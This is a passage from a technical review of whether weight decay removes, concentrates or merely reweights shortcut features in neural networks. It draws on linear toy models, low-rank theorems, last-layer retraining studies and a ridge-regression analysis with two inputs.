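The weak feature could be a second part of the shortcut, such as the texture of a background whose colour has strength 3. In that case, the row for λ = 0.5 shows concentration in the strict sense, because the number of directions that encode the background falls from two to one.

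If the shortcut has a strength of 0.4 and the core feature a strength of 3, then λ = 0.5 eliminates the shortcut and leaves the core feature at 2.5. The same rule can therefore remove the shortcut, as the removal view predicts, or do the reverse, depending on which feature is stronger. This would also explain why only a narrow range of weight decay worked for Ghitu and colleagues on DecoyMNIST. A useful λ has to be larger than the strength of the patch but smaller than that of most of the digit's features.

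The example has two weaknesses as a model of real shortcuts. First, it gives each feature its own pattern of outputs, whereas a shortcut and a core feature, by definition, predict the same label. A network for Waterbirds needs only one score, so AB has a single row and a single singular value, the length of that row. The penalty shortens the row and keeps its proportions. If all three features in the table fed one score, the row would have length 3.19, and λ = 1.2 would cut its entries to 1.87, 0.62 and 0.25. All three would reach zero together, at λ = 3.19. Such a network does use a single direction, but that direction mixes bird and background, so ablating it would remove both. Adding classes doesn't separate the shortcut from the core feature if each border colour points to the same output as the matching object.

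The second weakness is that the calculation assumes whitened inputs. When all inputs vary equally, a direction's strength measures only how well it predicts the outputs, so a border that predicts correctly 95% of the time would be weaker than a core feature that always does. The calculation leaves out the reasons networks rely on borders in practice. Borders cover many pixels, and a network can read their colour without any nonlinear processing, while the shape of a bird takes several layers to extract.

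### Fewer directions, but not fewer neurons

Most networks put an activation function between layers, usually ReLU, which passes positive numbers through and sets negative ones to zero. A ReLU unit with incoming weights u and outgoing weights v contributes

$$v \,\max(0,\; u \cdot x)$$

Doubling u and halving v leaves this contribution unchanged, so training can balance the two without changing the fit. The penalty is smallest when u and v have equal norms, where it equals λ‖u‖‖v‖. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2025), in *Low-rank bias, weight decay, and model merging in neural networks*, prove a version of this balance for whole layers. Once regularised training has converged, every layer has the same sum of squared weights, provided that multiplying all the weights by a constant only rescales the network's output.

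Splitting a unit into parallel copies doesn't change the total penalty. A unit whose incoming and outgoing norms are both 2 has a penalty of 4λ, and four parallel copies with norms of 1 and 1 have the same total penalty and produce the same output. Using units that point in different directions can increase the penalty. Suppose two units have perpendicular incoming weights of length 1 and outgoing weights of 1. On inputs that activate both, they produce the same output as one unit along their sum, which has length 1.41. The penalty is 2λ for the pair and 1.41λ for the single unit, so it pushes units that respond to the same inputs to line up. It can't merge units that respond to different inputs, because no single unit could replace them. A heavily regularised network might therefore carry a shortcut in hundreds of neurons but in only one direction.

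In *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks*, Doimo, Glielmo and colleagues (2021) found this kind of redundancy in trained image classifiers. They kept a random subset of the neurons in the last hidden layer, silenced the rest, and tested the network without retraining it. Above a certain size, a subset classified nearly all the training images correctly, and a linear map from its activations could reconstruct the whole layer almost perfectly. The reconstruction error looked like independent noise. They call such subsets *clones*. They also estimated the *intrinsic dimension* of each layer, the number of coordinates needed to describe how its activations vary.

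| Task | Neurons in the layer | Smallest clone | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit (MNIST) | 512 | about 50 | 2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 512 | about 100 | 12 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,024 | about 200 | 14 |

Clones did not appear when Doimo and colleagues trained the CIFAR-10 network without weight decay. They also did not appear on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, where even a layer of 8,192 neurons left a training error of about 8%. The argument about the weight penalty explains why copies can persist under weight decay, but not why they appear only when the network fits the training set perfectly. Heavy regularisation may prevent such a fit, as it did for Sagawa and colleagues on Waterbirds. Doimo and colleagues chose their weight decay for good performance, so their finding may not extend to penalties strong enough to prevent a perfect fit.

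Doimo's (2025) thesis, *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks*, states that wide networks learn redundant representations instead of overfitting to "spurious correlation", meaning accidental patterns in the training sample. A background that matches the label on 95% of the images is not accidental in that sense, so such a network would presumably learn redundant copies of it, as it would of any other useful feature.

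Redundancy also affects how researchers should look for a shortcut. If fifty neurons carry copies of it, silencing one changes almost nothing, and an experimenter might conclude that the network doesn't use the shortcut. Ablating the direction they share would reveal the dependence. Cloning may also partly explain why Barsbey and colleagues could delete so many neurons from networks trained with an L2 penalty.

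### What the low-rank theorems prove

The *rank* of a weight matrix is the number of independent directions it can pass on, and several groups have proved that weight decay lowers it. The simplest argument is that of Galanti, Gupte and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing the Implicit Bias of Regularized SGD in Rank Minimization*. In a fully connected layer, each training example contributes a matrix of rank one to the gradient, so a step of SGD on a batch of B examples adds a matrix of rank at most B. Weight decay meanwhile shrinks the contributions of all earlier steps exponentially. Only recent steps still matter, and their combined rank is limited. Up to a relative error ε, the layer has a rank of at most

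$$\frac{B\,\ln(2/\varepsilon)}{2\eta\lambda}$$

The proof assumes that late in training the size of the weights barely changes from one step to the next. It needs no assumption about the data, and versions of it cover convolutional and attention layers. But the limit on rank is often too loose to be useful. One of Galanti and colleagues' experiments uses layers 10,000 neurons wide with B = 6, η = 0.1 and λ = 0.008. For an error of 10%, the formula gives a maximum rank of about 11,200, but layers of that width can't have a rank above 10,000 anyway. The formula's qualitative predictions held up better in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where stronger decay, higher learning rates and smaller batches all lowered the average rank. The effect on test accuracy was marginal.

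Although high learning rates lowered rank in the ResNet-18 experiment above, Barsbey and colleagues found that they made the same architecture more accurate when the shortcut was misleading. The two groups used different data and measured different things, but a training setting that lowers rank evidently doesn't have to increase reliance on the shortcut.

Chen, Yi and Yang (2024) derive a much lower rank in *Towards Better Generalization*. They study a two-layer ReLU network with squared-error loss, and assume that the gradient, including the weight-decay term, is close to zero on every possible batch of a given size. The first layer's weight matrix is then close to a matrix of rank two, or of rank one if the weight decay is constant, as it normally is. They prove this by comparing two batches that differ in a single example. If both gradients are exactly zero, the two swapped examples must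 contribute the same matrix to the gradient. Repeating the comparison with other examples shows that they all contribute the same matrix.

This assumption is restrictive. Each example contributes a column of numbers multiplied by its input, so two images that are not multiples of each other can contribute the same matrix only if that matrix is zero. With constant decay, the weights are then zero as well. For real images, only the approximate version of the theorem is informative. It limits the distance to a rank-one matrix to 2Bε/λ, where B is the batch size and ε is the largest gradient norm on any batch. In Chen and colleagues' MNIST experiment, with batches of 64 and λ = 1, an ε of 10 would give a limit of 1,280, about five times the norm of the weight matrix at the start of training. They report that most gradient norms were below 50.

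The experiment is more convincing than the theorem. As λ rose from 0.00001 to 1, the *stable rank* of the first layer fell from 600 to about 1. (Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, so weak directions count only fractionally.) On a dataset of Californian house prices, the stable rank was close to 1 only at λ = 0.1 and above, and training error rose with weight decay. The collapse to one direction is thus an effect of heavy regularisation. However, both networks output a single number, and Chen and colleagues treat even the digits 0 to 9 as points on a scale. One direction is enough for such a network, whatever signals that direction combines, as in the single-score version of the example above.

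Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori prove that in a deep linear network with one output, any positive weight decay λ makes every hidden weight matrix rank one once training has converged. For nonlinear networks, they prove a weaker upper bound on the average stable rank, which falls as λ grows. They also trained a small ReLU network on artificial data and found that stronger decay lowered its stable rank even when the network got many training examples wrong. Low rank is therefore not evidence that a network has learned a good feature, or any feature.

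Their work on merging networks helps clarify what weight decay removes. They trained two networks on separate tasks with orthogonal inputs, then added the weights together. The merged network did nearly as well on each task as the original networks, but only if weight decay had been strong enough. In the first layer, this is because gradients add weight only along the training inputs, while decay erases everything else, including what is left of the random starting weights. This process does not remove a border that appears in every training image, because almost every gradient step renews the weights that respond to it.

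Kobayashi and colleagues' result is the closest to current practice, because transformers contain pairs of matrices that multiply each other directly, with no activation function in between. One pair determines which words in a text an attention layer connects, and another what information it passes along. When they trained a language model with 125 million parameters, stronger weight decay under AdamW clearly lowered the rank of both products, and the same happened in an image model trained on ImageNet. With decay fixed at 0.25 in the other layers, the language model's perplexity (a measure of its error in predicting text; lower is better) was 11.63 with no decay in the attention layers, 11.52 at 0.1 and 11.58 at 0.25. A little rank reduction therefore seems to help, but further reduction starts to undo the gain. The weights of Llama 2, a much larger model from Meta, also show the balance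 between paired matrices that the theory predicts.

None of these experiments included a planted shortcut, and none of the theorems shows which feature survives. Stable rank wouldn't show this either, because a network can have a stable rank close to 1 and still have a core feature a third as strong as its shortcut. With feature strengths of 3, 1 and 0.4, for example, the stable rank is already (9 + 1 + 0.16)/9, or 1.13, before any penalty.

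### Networks that use only a few directions of their input

The theorem most relevant to shortcuts involves no explicit weight decay. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, define a kind of simplicity bias with three conditions:

- The input has a subspace with few dimensions, P.
- If everything outside P is replaced with values from another input, the network's prediction almost never changes.
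- A new network trained only on what lies outside P is about as accurate as the original.

The third condition is what makes this a bias, since it means that the network ignores information that would have been sufficient.

Morwani and colleagues' theorem applies to a ReLU network with one hidden layer, infinitely many neurons and infinitely small training steps. The data's features are independent of each other within each class. A simple cut-off on one feature separates the classes. At least one other feature also separates them perfectly, but only with a nonlinear rule, such as "close to zero for one class and far from zero on either side for the other". If training converges, the network depends only on the feature with the simple cut-off, however many of the nonlinear ones there are. Its neurons end up as copies of two, which point in opposite directions along that feature.

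This theorem avoids the main weakness of the linear example, because all the features predict the same label and the network still drops all but one. The reason also suggests a link to weight decay. Training of this kind finds the network that separates the classes by a given margin with the smallest weights, and a weak L2 penalty has a similar effect. A heavy penalty might therefore strengthen the reliance on one feature, but this is an inference. The network in the theorem keeps whichever feature is linearly separable, which could be the object rather than the border colour.

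Morwani and colleagues tested the idea on Waterbirds by training a small network on the 2,048 features of a frozen, pretrained ResNet-50. They took P to be the three strongest directions of the small network's first layer, and combined the P part of one image's features with the rest of another's. The prediction for the combination differed from that for the first image 6.8% of the time and from that for the second image 36% of the time. The 36% is about what chance would give, since over three quarters of the birds are landbirds. Three directions out of 2,048 therefore determined nearly all of the network's predictions. When they removed those three directions and trained a new network on the rest, it reached 89.9% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for the original.

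The discarded directions therefore contained plenty of information about the label. Morwani and colleagues report average accuracy and didn't test the groups separately, so we don't know whether the three directions the network used encoded the bird, the background or a mixture. The result also fits the readout view quite well, because the features were frozen and only the small network on top determined which ones were used.

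In another experiment, they trained networks from larger starting weights, which change little during training, and the rank of the first layer stayed high throughout. Yet on MNIST-CIFAR, a two-dimensional subspace determined all but 0.5% of the predictions. A network with high-rank weights can still depend on very little of its input, so measuring the weights can't replace testing the predictions.

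### Which signal survives

*Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) addresses more directly which signals survive a penalty. It analyses the gradient of a two-layer network's first layer on data that vary much more in one direction than in any other. A wide coloured border would produce data like this. The gradient is roughly the sum of two rank-one parts. One follows the network's remaining errors, and the other follows the dominant direction in the data. Weight decay is not selective at either extreme, since weak decay suppresses neither part and strong enough decay overwhelms both.

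Under the bounds that Sonthalia and colleagues prove, the part of the gradient that follows the dominant direction can grow with the size of that direction, but the part that follows the errors can't. A medium penalty could therefore overwhelm the part that follows the errors without overwhelming the other. They don't claim that this happens, and their analysis covers single gradient steps, not the trained network. In their theory and on MNIST, adding random noise to the inputs instead suppresses the dominant direction and strengthens the part that follows the errors.

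Two studies did use data with shortcuts, and both link shortcuts to low rank. *Self-supervised debiasing using low rank regularization* (2022) reports that, in networks trained on a version of Coloured MNIST, the representation just before the last layer had lower rank the more often colour predicted the label correctly. This would be expected if colour takes few directions and the network stops needing the others. The paper's debiasing method adds a penalty on rank, then searches the network's errors for images that contradict the shortcut. The method assumes that pressure towards low rank makes a network rely more on the shortcut.

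Vadakkeeveetil Sreelatha, Kappiyath and colleagues (2024) start from a similar idea in *DeNetDM*. They prove that examples following the shortcut lie on a surface of lower rank than examples contradicting it, and that deeper networks are biased towards lower rank. They therefore train a deep network to capture the shortcut and a shallow one to capture the core features, then use both to train a third network, which outperformed earlier debiasing methods by about 5%.

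Both studies support the idea that pressure towards few directions favours a shortcut that is simpler than the core feature. That pressure comes from the data and an explicit rank penalty in the first study, and from depth in the second, rather than from weight decay. The experiments that do vary weight decay show that it lowers rank, but they use data without shortcuts. The claim that heavy weight decay concentrates a shortcut therefore combines two findings from separate experiments.

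## The view that regularisation changes the readout and leaves the features

The readout view, unlike the concentration view, holds that heavy regularisation leaves the representation mostly unchanged. Nearly all the evidence for this comes from last-layer retraining, so its strength depends on how well that method detects changes in a representation.

### Last-layer retraining, step by step

Kirichenko and colleagues, who introduced the method, apply it to Waterbirds like this:

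1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way on the biased data.
2. Throw away the last layer and freeze the rest.
3. Take labelled images that the network has not trained on, and drop images from the larger groups until all the groups are the same size. The two smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so this leaves 532.
4. Run these images through the frozen network, record their representations, and rescale each coordinate to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one.
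5. Fit a new readout by logistic regression with an L1 penalty. Repeat this for ten random selections of images and average the weights.

The penalty matters because a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 features, and about 500 images are too few to fit that many weights reliably. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

In the balanced images, the background doesn't predict the bird, so the new readout gains nothing by using it. If the retrained network still does badly on its worst group, the frozen layers probably lack information about the bird. If it does well, the frozen layers already contained that information and the old readout gave too much weight to the background.

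Kirichenko and colleagues found that the information was usually there. Retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on the CelebA hair-colour task. When they removed every mismatched image from the Waterbirds training set, retraining still raised worst-group accuracy from 31.9% to 89.9%. They also found that the score for a Waterbirds image was close to the sum of the scores for the bird alone and the background alone. The network seems to process the bird and the background more or less separately and add the results at the end, as the original network does in the toy example.

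Retraining the readout can fail when the shortcut agrees with the label on every training image. They tested this with images that stack an easy handwritten digit on top of a harder picture. The harder picture determines the label, but the digit usually agrees with that label. When the digit agreed on every training image, the networks scored 0% on their worst group. A new readout could still recover the harder picture if it was another digit or an item of clothing, but not if it was a car or a truck. When the digit agreed on 99% of the images or fewer, retraining the readout recovered even the cars and trucks almost as well as training without the shortcut did.

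### Robust training, early stopping and weight decay

Researchers had often assumed that networks resist shortcuts when they have learned better features. Izmailov and colleagues tested this in 2022 by training networks in different ways and then retraining the last layer of each. They used two text tasks as well as images. In MultiNLI, the network classifies whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it, or does neither, and the shortcut is the presence of negation words such as "never". In CivilComments, it identifies toxic comments, and the shortcut is any mention of certain groups, such as women or Muslims. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

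| Task | Ordinary training | With a new readout | GroupDRO | With a new readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 68.8% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 89.9% |
| CelebA hair colour | 44.0% | 89.4% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| MultiNLI | 67.5% | 72.6% | 73.5% | 73.3% |
| CivilComments | 61.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% | 77.3% |

GroupDRO is far ahead before retraining, but the two methods are within two points of each other afterwards, so its advantage was almost entirely in the readout.

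The GroupDRO figures depend on *early stopping*, which means using the network saved at the point in training with the best worst-group accuracy on validation data. When Izmailov and colleagues trained GroupDRO to the end on Waterbirds, its worst-group accuracy was 68.5%, but a new readout raised this to 88.2%. Early stopping, which is a form of regularisation, therefore improved accuracy by 22 points with the original readout and by less than two with a new one.

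Izmailov and colleagues then fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 using SGD with seven weight decay values from 0 to 0.01. On CelebA, zero weight decay gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about five points below the best setting, and the highest after it. The pattern was similar on Waterbirds, where zero weight decay trailed the best setting before retraining and came close to it afterwards. They conclude that on these datasets strong weight decay makes the last layer rely less on the shortcut but doesn't improve the features.

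The exception was FMOW, a collection of satellite images labelled with 62 types of building and land use, where some weight decay seemed to improve the features. FMOW is unusual because its groups are regions of the world, and the aim is to do well in regions with few training images, not to ignore the region. Its images also look very different from those in ImageNet, so the network has to learn more of its features during fine-tuning, when weight decay can affect them.

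Kirichenko and colleagues give exact figures for two values of λ on Waterbirds, with and without data augmentation (random crops and flips of the training images).

| Training | λ | Worst group, original readout | Worst group, new readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| With augmentation | 0.001 | 74.9% | 92.9% |
| With augmentation | 0.01 | 24.1% | 88.0% |
| Without augmentation | 0.001 | 73.4% | 90.9% |
| Without augmentation | 0.01 | 66.4% | 90.1% |

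These results fit the readout view about where the change happens. With augmentation, ten times more weight decay lowered accuracy by 51 points before retraining but only five after it. But the results conflict with Izmailov and colleagues on the direction of the change, since here more weight decay made the network depend more on the background. The 24.1% figure may be unreliable because it seems to come from a single run. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network with the same weight decay, learning rate and batch size, but for half as long and on a regenerated version of the dataset, and it reached 73.8%.

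This evidence could therefore support only the fairly narrow claim that, when a pretrained network is fine-tuned, moderate weight decay can increase or decrease the last layer's reliance on the shortcut but has little effect on how well a new readout can recover the core feature.

### Changes that retraining would miss

This claim leaves open whether the shortcut is still in the representation. All four toy networks fully represent the bird, including the one where the shortcut is eliminated and the one where it is concentrated. Each would get a perfect score after last-layer retraining, so that score can't be used to distinguish them.

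It also can't show that an improvement came from a change in the readout. Suppose weight decay weakened the background's colour and texture inside the toy network, so that the representation became (c, 0.4t, 0.4r), and left the readout weights at (1, 1, 1). The score for a waterbird in a forest would rise from −1 to 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 = +0.2, so the network would now classify it correctly. Worst-group accuracy would go up when measured before retraining and stay the same when measured after it. This is roughly the pattern on CelebA, but here it comes from a change in the representation.

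The rescaling in step 4 also hides some changes to the core feature. If weight decay shrank every coordinate that encodes the bird to a tenth of its size, the rescaling would undo this before the logistic regression began. The core feature can therefore become much weaker relative to the shortcut and still pass the test, even though this change greatly affects the original readout.

Izmailov and colleagues also fitted new readouts to predict the shortcut instead of the label, again on balanced data. On CelebA, gender became harder to predict during fine-tuning in many of their networks, while on Waterbirds the background showed no consistent trend. Comparing this measure across values of weight decay could have settled part of the question, but they report that comparison only for MultiNLI, where they fine-tuned the language model BERT with AdamW.

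| λ | Label, original readout | Label, new readout | Negation, new readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.1% | 73.8% | 83.6% |
| 1 | 63.2% | 74.6% | 90.1% |
| 3 | 43.0% | 66.0% | 94.4% |
| 10 | 23.4% | 39.9% | 66.0% |
| 30 | 15.2% | 28.9% | 59.3% |
| 100 | 1.7% | 3.2% | 53.0% |

All of these are worst-group accuracies. Guessing would give about 33% for the label and 50% for negation. The values of λ are less extreme than they look, because PyTorch's form of AdamW multiplies them by the learning rate, which was only 0.00001. Decay alone would shrink each weight over training by about 28% at λ = 1, 62% at λ = 3 and 96% at λ = 10.

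At λ = 1 the readout view fits the core feature quite well, since a new readout recovers that feature slightly better than before. At λ = 3 average accuracy has fallen from 82.3% to 74.5%, so the penalty is probably heavy by any definition. The features have clearly changed, because the label is now harder to recover from them and the shortcut is easier to recover. At λ = 10 the label is barely recoverable. Worst-group accuracy is 43 points lower than at λ = 0 with the original readout and 34 points lower with a new one, so most of the damage is now in the features. No amount of weight decay improved the original network's worst-group accuracy.

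One possible reason is that weight decay pulls weights towards zero, not towards their pretrained values, so a strong penalty erases what the network learned in pretraining. A BERT network that Izmailov and colleagues trained from random weights looks like a more extreme version of the network at λ = 3. A new readout recovered the label from it only 45.4% of the time, but recovered negation 94.9% of the time. A network can easily learn to spot "never" from the MultiNLI training set alone, but it seems to need pretraining to learn much about whether two sentences contradict each other.

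### Features that were there before training

Pretraining also limits what the image experiments can show. Izmailov and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, fitted a new readout without fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds, and got 88.2% accuracy on the worst group. Fine-tuning raised this only to 92.9%. With a larger network, ConvNext Large, fine-tuning made almost no difference (94.0% before and 94.3% after). For this reason, they warn against using Waterbirds as a main test of feature learning. Their weight decay sweep on Waterbirds shows that moderate decay doesn't destroy features the network already had, but it gives little evidence about how decay affects features while a network is learning them.

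When Kirichenko and colleagues trained the same architecture on Waterbirds from random weights, retraining raised worst-group accuracy from 6.9% to only 53.9%. The representation was poor, presumably because the training set is too small for a network to learn about birds without pretraining. On CelebA, which is over thirty times larger, retraining a network that also started from random weights raised the figure from 39.8% to 85.0%, so the readout view doesn't depend entirely on pretraining. Neither experiment varied weight decay.

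The image sweep also tested λ only up to 0.01, a hundredth of the heavy penalty Sagawa and colleagues used on Waterbirds. The MultiNLI results are a reason to expect the features to change somewhere between those two values.

Studies without a planted shortcut are also evidence against the view that weight decay generally leaves features alone. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that linear probes on every layer's representations tended to classify texts more accurately when language models were pretrained with more weight decay. The redundant copies that Doimo describes also depended on weight decay. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025), weight decay changed which rule one-layer transformers learned. Every network trained with weight decay learned a rule based on counting symbols, but 18 of the 30 trained without it learned a rule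 based on the first symbol of a sequence, which got only about 55% of unfamiliar sequences right. These studies applied weight decay while the networks were learning their features, whereas most of the evidence for the readout view comes from fine-tuning.

### Why a new readout helps

Some later studies found that retraining the last layer on held-out data helped even when that data had the same shortcut as the training set. This would support the readout view, since it would mean that the original readout was simply badly fitted. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) investigates why this retraining helps.

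Their initial hypothesis involved *neural collapse*, in which the representations of all the training images in a class shrink towards a single point. Most waterbirds in the training images are on water, so the point for that class would mostly reflect waterbirds on water, and a readout fitted to it would be biased. Held-out images would not have collapsed, so a readout fitted to them might do better. The experiments did not support this. Across four standard datasets, the networks had not fully collapsed even after more than three times the usual amount of training, and the measure Hill and colleagues used differed by less than a factor of ten between training and held-out images.

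They then varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, separately in the training set and the held-out set, while keeping the amount of data constant. Retraining helped substantially only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. It gave no real improvement when the balance was the same, and did harm when the balance was worse. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, the worst-group accuracy of a retrained network closely followed that of a network trained entirely on data with the held-out set's balance, with a correlation above 0.9. The earlier successes had come from procedures that improved the balance indirectly, for example by equalising the classes.

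This supports part of the readout view. The features a network learns from badly skewed data are good enough that, with a new readout, it does about as well as a network trained on balanced data throughout. Ordinary training also seems to leave the shortcut in the representation, because otherwise a badly balanced held-out set would do much less harm.

If regularisation changes the readout and leaves the features, weight decay looks like a poor substitute for retraining the readout on balanced data. Retraining helps because it uses examples in which the shortcut fails. Weight decay adds no such examples, so the readout still learns from data in which the shortcut nearly always works. That may be why the best weight decay setting gained about five points on CelebA in Izmailov and colleagues' experiments, while a new readout fitted to balanced data gained 45.

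### Which layers are responsible

Retraining shows that a good readout can repair most of the damage, but not that the readout caused it. To test the cause separately, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, divided each network into six blocks, the last of which is the readout. They trained some blocks on clean data, in which the shortcut was uninformative, and the others at the same time on skewed data, in which the shortcut almost always matched the label.

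Their results for a pretrained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds imply the following error rates on test images with random backgrounds.

| Earlier layers trained on | Readout trained on | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Clean data | Clean data | 2.1% |
| Clean data | Skewed data | about 2.2% |
| Skewed data | Clean data | about 7.4% |
| Skewed data | Skewed data | 18.2% |

Putting a clean readout on top of skewed features removed 67% to 88% of the extra error across three datasets and four architectures. This is close to what the readout view predicts, but the remaining 12% to 33% must be due to worse features.

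The second row is harder to reconcile with this view. A readout trained on skewed data hardly used the background when the layers below it had been trained on clean data. Training on skewed data must therefore change the earlier layers in a way that makes the background easy to use. The readout mattered slightly more on CelebA, where it accounted for up to 17.5% of the effect. Where the change happens depends on the shortcut. It was mostly in the middle of the network for a digit stamped in the corner of CIFAR-10 images, and mostly in the block just before the readout for gender in CelebA.

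Weight decay could therefore change a network's reliance on a shortcut by acting on the earlier layers as well as on the readout. Tsoy and Konstantinov came close to testing this. They retrained three of the architectures on skewed data with ten times more or ten times less weight decay in one block or two neighbouring blocks, and measured how much of the lost accuracy came back. If the readout view is right, changing the decay in the last layer should have had the largest effect. In their statistical model of the results, where 1 would mean a complete recovery, every coefficient for weight decay was within about 0.02 of zero, including the one for the last layer. Changing the learning rate by a factor of three produced coefficients of up to 0.45. They used AdamW, and if their starting value for weight decay was low, even ten times more may have been too little to matter. But the experiment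 does not support the idea that weight decay works mainly through the readout.

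## Does a stronger penalty weaken the shortcut or the core feature first?

Weight decay can fix shortcut learning only if it weakens the shortcut more than the core feature. In a linear regression with one core input and one shortcut input, the penalty weakens the core feature from the start and creates reliance on a shortcut that the unpenalised model does not use. Neural networks differ mainly because they can memorise the training examples that contradict the shortcut, which is also why a heavy penalty sometimes helps them.

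### A regression with two inputs

Suppose the label y is +1 or −1. The core input is a·y, which always has the right sign. The shortcut input is b·s, where s is +1 or −1 and usually equals y. The constants a and b set the sizes of the two inputs, and r is the average of ys over the training data. In the examples below r = 0.9, which means that the shortcut agrees with the label 95% of the time, as in Waterbirds. Ridge regression, which is least squares with an L2 penalty, picks the weights that minimise

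$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w_c\,a y - w_s\,b s)^2\big] + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\,(w_c^2 + w_s^2)$$

Setting both derivatives to zero gives two equations:

$$(a^2+\lambda)\,w_c + abr\,w_s = a, \qquad abr\,w_c + (b^2+\lambda)\,w_s = br$$

Their solution is

$$w_c = \frac{a\,[\,b^2(1-r^2)+\lambda\,]}{D}, \qquad w_s = \frac{br\lambda}{D}, \qquad D = (a^2+\lambda)(b^2+\lambda) - a^2b^2r^2$$

At λ = 0 the shortcut's weight is zero, because the core input alone fits every example and any use of the shortcut would add errors on the 5% of examples where it is wrong. The table shows the effect of a penalty when a = 1 and b = 2, for an example labelled +1.

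| λ | Core contribution | Shortcut contribution | Output, shortcut agrees | Output, shortcut reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.39 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.91 | −0.01 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.79 | −0.27 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.31 | −0.17 |

By λ = 0.3 the model gets every reversed example wrong, but its accuracy on data like the training data has fallen only from 100% to 95%.

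Even a tiny penalty has this effect. Lowering the core weight by a small amount ε from its unpenalised value reduces the penalty by about λε. If the shortcut makes up the lost output, the extra squared error and the penalty on the shortcut's own weight are both proportional to ε², which is much smaller. The total loss is therefore always lower with some reliance on the shortcut.

The size of this effect depends on how large the shortcut signal is. A stronger signal needs smaller weights, so doubling the size of an input cuts the penalty on using it to a quarter, whether or not the input is reliable.

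The output on a reversed example is

$$a\,w_c - b\,w_s = \frac{a^2b^2(1-r^2) - \lambda\,(b^2r - a^2)}{D}$$

D is positive, so the output can become negative only if b²r is greater than a². In that case, the prediction flips once λ exceeds a²b²(1 − r²)/(b²r − a²), which is 0.76/2.6, or about 0.29, in the example. With a fainter shortcut of size b = 0.5, b²r is 0.225, so no penalty flips the prediction. The output on a reversed example is 0.68 at λ = 0.1, 0.36 at λ = 1 and 0.07 at λ = 10.

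Even so, the penalty does not remove the faint shortcut. The ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's is

$$\frac{b\,w_s}{a\,w_c} = \frac{b^2 r\,\lambda}{a^2\,[\,b^2(1-r^2)+\lambda\,]}$$

In this model, a stronger penalty increases the shortcut's share of the output for any a and b. As λ grows, the ratio of the shortcut's contribution to the core feature's rises from zero towards b²r/a², which is 3.6 for the large shortcut and 0.225 for the faint one.

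The exception is a shortcut that is always right in training (r = 1). The reversed output is then (a² − b²)/(a² + b² + λ), so the larger input determines the prediction at any positive penalty. This fits the earlier results on DecoyMNIST, where the shortcut is a faint patch, and on CIFAR-10 with borders that always match the label, where the shortcut is large.

### Tuning the penalty on ordinary test data

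In the two-input example there is no reason to choose a positive λ, because λ = 0 already gives perfect accuracy. But real data are noisy and limited, so some penalty usually improves accuracy on new data of the same kind. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) shows that this improvement comes with more reliance on the shortcut.

In one analysis of linear regression, the core and shortcut parts of each example have many coordinates and the labels are noisy. Reliance on the shortcut is measured by keeping an example's shortcut part, replacing its core part with one from an unrelated example, and computing the covariance between the model's output and the original label. A model that ignores the shortcut scores zero, as does the unpenalised model when its score is averaged over the label noise. As the penalty strength λ grows, the score rises and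 then falls.

The penalty strength λ that gives the lowest test loss on ordinary data provably lies in the range where reliance on the shortcut still rises with λ, provided that the core coordinates are uncorrelated and equally variable and that there are many more examples than coordinates. Under those conditions, tuning λ in the usual way produces a model that uses the shortcut, and a slightly stronger penalty would increase that reliance.

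Reliance on the shortcut eventually falls at very heavy penalties because all the model's outputs shrink towards zero. In the table above, the shortcut contributes less at λ = 10 than at λ = 1, but the prediction on reversed examples is still wrong.

Bombari and Mondelli also derive an upper limit on how much the model relies on the shortcut. The limit is higher when the shortcut varies a lot along its strongest direction (large b) and lower when the core feature leaves much of the shortcut undetermined (large 1 − r²). To test the effect of strong directions, they took CIFAR-10 photographs of boats and trucks and partly equalised the variance of the background across directions, then fitted a regression at a fixed λ of 1. The more they equalised the variance, the less the model relied on the background.

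### Can an L2 penalty increase a shortcut's coefficient?

The two-input example contradicts a published result. Hong and colleagues compare five penalties applied to a final linear layer. Its inputs are known concepts, which the researchers know to be causes of the label, and a mixture of unknown concepts and shortcuts, which they cannot tell apart. The penalties are:

- L1, applied only to the mixture.
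- L2, also applied only to the mixture.
- EYE, which combines L1 and L2 and favours the known concepts.
- Causal regularisation, an L2 penalty that is heavier on inputs that are less likely to be causes of the label.
- Causal effect regularisation, an L2 penalty that is heavier on inputs with a smaller estimated effect on the label.

L2 can make a shortcut's coefficient larger, although they claim in their first proposition that only L1 and EYE, of the five penalties, can do so. The two-input example meets all their assumptions if its core feature is one of the unknown concepts, and in it the shortcut's coefficient under L2 rises from 0 to 0.14 as λ goes from 0 to 0.1.

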